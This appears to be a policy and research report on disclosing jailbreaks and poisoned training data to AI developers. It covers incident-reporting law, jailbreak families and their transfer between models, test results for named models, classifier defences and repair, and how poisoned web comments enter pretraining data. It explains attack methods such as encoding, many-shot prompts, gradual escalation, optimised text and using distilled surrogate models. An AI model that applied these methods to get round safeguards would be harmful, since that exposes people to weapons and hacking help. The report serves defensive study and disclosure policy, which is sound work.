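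Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that only a tester has used leads to none of these, and neither does a poisoned dataset that the developer discards before training.

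The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It sets the deadlines in the table and also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. An attacker who broke into a developer's systems to alter its training data might cause such a breach even if the trained model never harmed anyone. Posting the same false text on public websites, where the developer later collected it, would not involve a break-in.

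Safety reports under the Code could also alert the AI Office to a jailbreak that has caused no harm. Signatories send the Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. A universal jailbreak that produced reliable instructions for a biological weapon could well do so, but the narrow jailbreak that Anthropic describes probably would not.

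SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or modifies them. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A jailbreak does not fit this definition, because it is the user who deceives. A backdoor might fit if it made the model hide its actions from the developer's monitoring, but not if it had never been triggered.

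New York's legislature came closer to covering jailbreaks that haven't yet caused harm. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could have met that test before anyone was hurt. New York later amended the Act to follow California's approach. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines safety incidents much as SB 53 does.

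Developers can therefore share most jailbreaks found in testing without having to file a report under any of these laws. The Fable order is a better reason for caution than these laws, because the government issued it when no reportable incident had occurred.

Under the California and New York laws, a developer could learn of a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help make a chemical weapon and have no duty to report it as an incident until someone used it to cause harm. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring confidential notice of the most dangerous jailbreaks and promising that the notice alone would not lead to a penalty. But they would first have to define "most dangerous" clearly enough that a developer and an official would classify the same jailbreak the same way.

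## Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on others

Developers benefit most from sharing jailbreak reports when the same jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If each model had only its own weaknesses, Google would learn little about Gemini from Anthropic's warnings. In practice, some jailbreaks work on several weakly protected models, while the best safeguards now stop most of the common ones.

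### Why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first clear explanation, identifying two causes. One is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction the model would normally follow.

The other cause is that refusal training covers far fewer languages, codes and file formats than a model learns to read during pre-training. The model may therefore answer a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

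Both causes arise from a training process that most developers share, which is one reason to expect the same jailbreaks to work on different models.

### The main families of technique

Role-play exploits a model's training to follow instructions. The user sets up a character or story that seems to require the harmful answer, as the pupil did by asking the homework tutor for a play. A user can similarly claim authority by posing as someone entitled to the information. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave compares many of the most effective techniques to tricking a gullible person.

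An attacker can disguise a request by putting it into another language, a code or a picture of text. The model can still read it, but its refusal training may not cover that form, and a classifier that recognises only plain wording may let it through.

Another family of jailbreaks fills the prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It exploits a model's ability to pick up and continue a pattern in its input. Gleave adds that developers do most of their later training on short conversations, so a very long prompt also falls outside what that training covered.

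In a gradual conversation, the user starts with harmless questions and goes a little further each time. This exploits the way a model interprets each message in light of earlier ones, and it can defeat a safeguard that checks each message separately.

Optimised text is a string of characters that software has repeatedly adjusted to make a model less likely to refuse. It often looks like gibberish. It exploits the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, and finding it requires either access to the model's weights or many trial prompts.

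Attackers usually combine these families. Gleave finds that almost none of the techniques in FAR.AI's collection works by itself.

### What transfer means and how to test it

Transfer is the success of an attack, found on one model, against another model. The transfer rate from model A to model B is the chance that an attack works on B, given that it works on A:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that work on both ÷ attacks that work on A

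Suppose 100 attacks work on model A, 40 work on model B and 30 work on both. The transfer rate is 30 per cent from A to B but 75 per cent from B to A, so a report about model B would be a better guide to model A's weaknesses than the reverse.

The share of successful attacks on model A that also work on model B should be compared with the share of all attacks that work on B. If both are 30 per cent, an attack that worked on A is no more likely to work on B than attacks in general. A fair test must therefore include attacks that failed on A.

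Testers should also use the same harmful requests on both models, record the exact versions and settings, and collect several answers to each prompt, because a model's answers vary. They then have to check whether each answer contains the harmful help requested. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) warn in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weak automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes jailbreaks seem to transfer more often than they do.

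A single setting can greatly change how often a jailbreak works. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded up to 88 per cent of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Turning on the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, roughly halved that rate.

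### The first strong evidence

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used software to optimise text against open-weight models and then tried it on closed ones (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that their prompts optimised on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

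An attacker could therefore prepare a jailbreak on their own computer, where no company could monitor the attempts, and use it on a commercial model only when it was ready. But those numbers are for models that developers have long since replaced. Gleave thinks that optimised text prepared on open-weight models now transfers less well because companies' training methods have diverged. Attackers can still search for such text by querying the target model directly, but that gives the developer more chances to notice them.

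### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on a second. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the first model by the average of its ten scores, and counted it as successful on the second if its highest score was at least 0.5.

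The researchers also measured how similarly each pair of models represented text internally. They gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the list of numbers that each model computed for each prompt. For each prompt in each model, they then found the 100 other prompts whose lists were closest to that prompt's list. Two models might both place a question about bread near questions about cake, or one might place it near other short questions. The similarity score is the number of pairings between a prompt and a nearby prompt that the two models share, divided by the number that occur in either model.

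The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks, so similarity makes transfer likely but is not its only cause. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then used distillation to make three pairs of models more alike. In each pair, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, along with some of its own refusals. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator became more likely to work on the original. This is better evidence that similarity aids transfer than the comparison of existing models, although distillation may also have changed something else that affects transfer.

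An attacker could therefore build an imitation of a closed model without sending the original any suspicious requests, then develop jailbreaks on the imitation. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share information about unauthorised distillation because it copies their models' capabilities. If these results hold for frontier models, distillation also gives attackers a better model on which to test jailbreaks.

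The experiment was limited to models with at most 70 billion parameters and without the outside classifiers that protect many commercial products. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers because they believe more refusal training can't fix the weakness that similar models share. They also point to cases where transfer failed. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) could not find image-based jailbreaks that transferred between models that read pictures, and Meade and colleagues (2024) found that supposedly universal strings of optimised text were not universal.

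### Old prompts and adapted attacks

Exact copies of published jailbreaks now rarely work on the leading models. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models' safety and security, scores resistance to jailbreaks out of 100. Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored about 95 or more on two sets of published attacks, one of which used ciphers. But on an adaptive attack, which revises the prompt in response to the model's answers, Claude scored 96, GPT-5 75, Grok 38 and Gemini 20.

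A developer that receives a jailbreak report from a competitor could try the exact prompt, see it fail and wrongly conclude that its own model is safe. The report is more useful if it explains the underlying method or includes variants of the prompt.

Knowing a jailbreak's family is also not enough to tell which models are at risk. Cisco found that five approaches, including role-play and gradual escalation, accounted for most of the conversations in which an attack succeeded, but each approach worked far more often on the most exposed model than on the least exposed. Overall, attacks over several messages succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 25 per cent on GPT-5.4 and between 11 and 16 per cent on Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8 per cent, although it did relatively poorly against single-message attacks.

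These differences suggest that developers can do much to stop a shared weakness from becoming a working jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers train nearly all state-of-the-art models against known attacks, but that safeguards in general vary in how common and effective they are.

### How FAR.AI compared four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard provides the most detailed comparison because FAR.AI applied the same attacks to every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 67 techniques used in these attacks. Most came from research papers, public code and online communities, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, 21 support it (for example by claiming authority), 17 disguise it and 6 follow up on the model's first answer.

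The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 without tailoring them to any particular model. The researchers adapted most published techniques instead of copying the prompts, because developers often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

They tested these 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests were openly malicious, and half were technical questions with little legitimate use. Three automated checks assessed whether each answer complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful details a full answer would include.

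To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. A universal jailbreak had to succeed at least 75 per cent of the time on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
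|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Without a jailbreak, all four models refused nearly every request. The researchers put each of the 360 requests to each model ten times. Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude on none. An ordinary user could easily have thought the four models were equally safe.

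FAR.AI ran the first round on the two strongest models, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium level of reasoning, and ran Grok and Gemini at their highest level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so these settings did not favour Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Biology was an exception to the weak results. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on Gemini, and neither search found one on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, therefore wrongly describes a $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems each blocked at least 80 per cent of the plain biological requests before the model began to answer, but none of the hacking requests. Both companies can evidently build stronger safeguards,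 but seem to have concentrated on biology. Gleave explains that developers' voluntary commitments focused on biology first, and that dangerous biological questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones.

The costs are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI calculated the $58 by dividing the cost of its random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, with enough trials to be confident that one is reliable. For hacking on Grok, the first method gives $24 and the second $206. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under either one.

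### What the results show about transfer

FAR.AI did not publish a transfer rate, but its counts show that none of the 448 attacks that were universal on Grok was universal on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those attacks may still have worked on a few individual requests.

Grok and Gemini must share many jailbreaks. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. That is at least half of the attacks that were universal on Gemini. But because 77 per cent of all the expert attacks were universal on Grok, about 178 would be expected to be universal on both even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. The overlap matters to both companies, but it does not prove that the models share a flaw that causes it.

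Some individual techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped on one model or in one domain and did little elsewhere. A developer still has to test its own model, but a competitor's report can help it decide what to test first.

### What finding no jailbreak proves

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks shows that they are rare among the possible combinations, but some could still exist. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true proportion is probably lower. But even at that rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

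The automated checks could also have missed some successful jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's team checked 600 answers by hand, the software had wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful attacks as successes, but had missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests might score only 69 per cent and fall below the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too low, including any that are zero.

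The test also left out adaptive attacks, which can be particularly effective against well-protected models but cost more to run. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. A jailbreak that unlocks only a narrow set of tasks, like the one Amazon reported on Claude Fable 5 in June, could also miss the threshold. FAR.AI tested Fable in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers in response to Amazon's report.

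The models that passed FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards may still be insecure. The standard requires only that none of these techniques, in any known or easily found form, can reliably get usable help with the weapons and attacks FAR.AI tested. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that others already use. A model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection.

Jailbroken answers can also be less useful than they look. FAR.AI checked whether they were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Gleave describes earlier research in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent, and newer work by Anthropic that found almost no such loss in recent frontier models. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers less accurate.

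### Replies and later models

FAR.AI sent the four companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct mistakes and improve their safeguards. None seems to have replied publicly. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, but its published results so far appear to cover only the July versions and their immediate predecessors.

Other organisations have published comparisons since then. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 in August and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest on its list. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28, so a newer model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. OpenAI's own assessment is that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

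Google's newer models have done well on a different problem, prompt injection. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan tested models against it, allowing up to 15 attacks in each case. Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This does not show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a model can learn to ignore instructions hidden in a web page and still give dangerous help to a user who asks for it directly.

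### Who gains from a shared report

A report about a common jailbreak most helps the developer with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI already stop the combinations that FAR.AI tried, so they would learn little from a list of the combinations that work on Grok. SpaceXAI and Google could use the same list to find gaps and check their fixes. Free-riding is therefore more likely in a voluntary exchange, because the developers with the strongest safeguards would gain the least from it despite having the most to teach.

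Gleave suggests that companies help the weaker developers build defences by sharing the examples they use to teach refusal and their methods for generating them. Developers' defences need not be identical. In the test, Anthropic's systems blocked every plain harmful request before Claude began to answer. OpenAI's systems blocked few of the chemical ones at that stage, but testers still found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

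A developer that receives a jailbreak prompt also needs to test its model against other jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 almost completely resisted the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, but hundreds of FAR.AI's combinations worked on it.

A new jailbreak that works on a model with some of the strongest safeguards is more urgent for all developers. Unless it depends on a quirk of that company's classifiers, developers with weaker safeguards are likely to be vulnerable too. The finder can't tell whether it works elsewhere without testing other models or warning people who can test them.

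### Moving to another model

FAR.AI describes an attacker's search for a less protected model as a race in which the attacker may give up, be noticed by a security team or find a model that helps. Each company sees only the attempts on its own service. If Anthropic bans an account for seeking help with explosives, Google may not know about the ban when the same person signs up for Gemini. Sharing information about attackers could reduce this problem even when their jailbreaks don't work on other models.

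A poorly protected model poses less risk if it knows little about weapons than if it can answer questions about them like an expert. As more models reach that level, attackers have more models worth trying to jailbreak.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of the problem. Some resist jailbreaks well as released. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.46 overall for jailbreak resistance in *aiXamine*, ahead of Claude 4.5 at 98.46. But those scores don't measure how the model behaves after a user downloads it and fine-tunes away its refusals. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has broken each new frontier open-weight model within hours.

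Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. American companies can make their services safer by sharing jailbreaks with each other, but this can't stop someone from misusing an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

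## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A jailbreak report is useful only if the developer can act on it. Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that the developer can, and an embargo makes little sense if no fix will ever be ready.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing content issues takes a long time and work across disciplines. They point out that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides are partly right. A developer can sometimes block a reported technique within weeks, but doing so without also blocking harmless requests takes longer and needs specialist knowledge. Attackers can also look for another technique once one is blocked.

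### How developers repair a jailbreak

One option is to retrain the model. The developer's staff write variants of the reported prompt, pair each with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They also include harmless requests in the same form so that the model doesn't learn, for example, to refuse every request for a poem after one jailbreak used a poem. They then have to repeat their other tests, since further training can change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

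Retraining has a mixed record. Angell and colleagues doubt that more refusal training can remove the weakness that similar models share. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) cite a defence that changed how a model represents harmful material internally. The defence made models much more resistant to jailbreaks, but people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

The other option is to leave the model unchanged and train a classifier. The developer takes the reported prompt, uses another AI model to generate many variants, and mixes them with harmless requests. It trains the classifier to tell the two apart, then chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Before using the classifier, the developer tests it on variants that were not in the training data and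 on ordinary traffic.

### Learning from a single example

Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from one successful example of each jailbreak technique. They used six published techniques, including Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking and ciphers, against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. A classifier screened the prompts sent to each model.

For each technique, the researchers gave the example to another AI model, which summarised the method and made 1,000 attempts at writing new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers then compared five ways of using these prompts, and training the classifier further worked best. On average, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent for the techniques in the examples and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions. One altered version used Morse code, when the classifier had been trained only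 on examples with other codes.

The average success rate of attacks was 12 per cent after the classifier was retrained with the original examples alone, and about 1.3 per cent with the full set of generated variants. A simpler filter that looked for patterns of text did well against familiar attacks but less well against altered ones. A developer that blocks only the wording in a report may therefore leave most of the vulnerability in place.

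These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, and a real attacker could study the new classifier and adapt to it. The method also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak, so a developer can't learn from a technique that a criminal keeps private. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend bug bounties and monitoring. They add that a fast response may not be enough when a single harmful answer could do great damage before the developer fixes the jailbreak.

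### Classifiers that learn from written rules

A developer can also try to block techniques that nobody has reported yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

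An AI model without refusal training writes requests and answers of each kind. Software then translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses the results to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut the answer off partway through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

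Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, defined as one that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Engineers can remove a bug like that completely, as OpenSSL's developers did with Heartbleed.

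The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Its replacement cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. There were about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

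In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got all eight answers, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. So classifiers that stop more than 95 per cent of a fixed set of prompts can still fail against people who keep trying.

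The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on what it found.

### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

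Further tests showed that attackers could sometimes get past the original classifiers by scattering the parts of a harmful request through harmless text, or by making the model answer in code words that only made sense alongside the question. These attacks worked because one classifier read the question and the other read the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads both together.

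The new classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair, so the researchers put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the full classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

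| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then full classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

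If the older classifiers added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, the final version would add less than 1 per cent. It refuses 0.05 per cent of exchanges, including those it is right to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But in their own comparison the older system refused only 0.073 per cent, so the improvement may be much smaller than the 0.38 per cent figure suggests.

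The evidence that the final version is harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test had to get the model to answer all eight questions. The paid testers had not found one for the preceding version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

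Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful by forcing attackers to disguise their requests. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions. Under two disguises that had worked against the older classifiers, its score fell to 32 and 49 per cent. The two disguises lowered accuracy by different amounts, though, so attackers may find another that lowers it even less.

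### The repair of Claude Fable 5

After the US government restricted Fable 5 over the jailbreak Amazon reported, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic's most quoted figure, that the new classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of cases, covers only "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". The announcement doesn't give the number of trials or a success rate for altered versions of the technique. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

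The new classifier adds to what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and it counts Amazon's jailbreak among the minor ones that only get the model to answer requests within the margin.

The margin makes Fable less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic wants Fable to refuse all requests to write ransomware and, for now, most requests to write code that exploits a security hole. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also block many requests that mainly help defenders, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The June repair made Fable flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

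A developer can later narrow a safeguard that blocks too many harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable's biology classifier. At launch, Fable blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and outside experts. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. After the update, Fable passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It still passes on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it.

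This is much closer to the long, cross-disciplinary work that Google described. A developer in a hurry can stop a jailbreak by blocking too much, then work with specialists to decide what to unblock. Anthropic also expects some jailbreaks to take a long time to patch because they exploit a basic ability of the model. Its draft severity scale lets assessors give such jailbreaks a higher grade.

### How long it takes to find another jailbreak

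The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how two leading systems released six months apart handled requests about biological weapons. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but the later one took them more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

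AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, but it had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A beginner would probably need far longer than 7 hours to find one, but could skip the search if an expert published it.

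Like FAR.AI, AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biological weapons. Timm and colleagues later found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biological jailbreaks that expert-guided tests had found on Grok 4.3, but that it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other subject. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public contest, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attacks.

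AISI's tests of newer models gave similar results. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so outsiders don't know whether the fix worked.

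Penligent, a security vendor, reports that according to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026. The testers had extensive inside information about the safeguards and developed some of the jailbreaks within hours. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* summarises tests from the same month in which FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol without adaptive attacks. A developer can therefore block the common techniques while its model remains vulnerable to an expert who keeps changing the attack.

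### Why a low success rate is not enough

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In December 2026 the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

A rate of 1.4 per cent sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

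chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent. Fifty attempts give an attacker about an even chance. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 100 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

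Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be much lower or higher. Suppose 14 out of every 1,000 jailbreak prompts always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1.4 per cent, but someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1.4 per cent chance of success. Someone who gets a working prompt from a friend will succeed every time. Attackers also use refusals to improve their next attempt, while developers learn from attacks and may close the attacker's account.

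Gray Swan's public contests suggest that successes are concentrated among a minority of people. Its totals, shown alongside a contest in November 2026, cover 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8 per cent of the time. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, whereas at the overall rate almost everyone who made 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once. Some of the others may have made very few attempts. Those who succeeded did so 133 times on average, probably because some were more skilled or reused techniques that worked.

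A single forbidden answer is also rarely enough to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expert knowledge would need detailed and reliable answers to most of their questions. If someone needed 20 answers and each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of producing one, they would need more than 1,400 attempts on average, giving the developer many chances to notice them. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, so developers should fix one quickly even if it was hard to find.

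### What "fixed" can mean

Developers can show how well a model resists a reported jailbreak, even though they can't show that no others remain. A useful claim of a fix would say how often the original prompt and new variants still work, and what share of related harmless requests the model now refuses. Someone other than the developer should write some of the variants, because a classifier may have learned only the wording in the report. Outside testers should use the same version as customers, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model or its classifiers.

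A clearing house could end an embargo once the model passed such a test, or on a set date if it hadn't passed by then. It could then publish the results and a general description of the technique, but not the working prompts.

This kind of fix requires the developer to control the model, so it can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests such models without outside classifiers, to reflect how a determined attacker would use them. A private warning can still help companies that host such a model protect their services, and help its developer improve the next version.

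For open-weight models, the most important safety work has to happen before release. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain material from training data can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. It is not yet clear how precisely this works in practice. If it works, a jailbreak would be less dangerous because the model would lack some harmful knowledge.

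## Whether poisoned training data can be reported in the same way

A jailbreak report goes to the model's developer or host, because nobody else can change the model's safeguards. Poisoned data may be on a third party's website, in a dataset that several companies download, or in the training data of a finished model. Where the poisoned data is therefore determines who should receive a report and what they can do about it.

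### How poison gets into training data

Pre-training is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, because developers collect much of its text from the open web. An attacker can set up pages, edit Wikipedia or post comments on other people's sites, but doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, or which will pass the filters that remove duplicates, spam and badly written text.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the results through the tools behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9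 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages containing them then passed the filters. For a page chosen at random, that gives:

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on real websites, so if many sites block automated comments, they may have overestimated the share of attempts that would succeed. They also tested advertisements, which worked poorly because a crawler like Common Crawl's doesn't save the advert's text.

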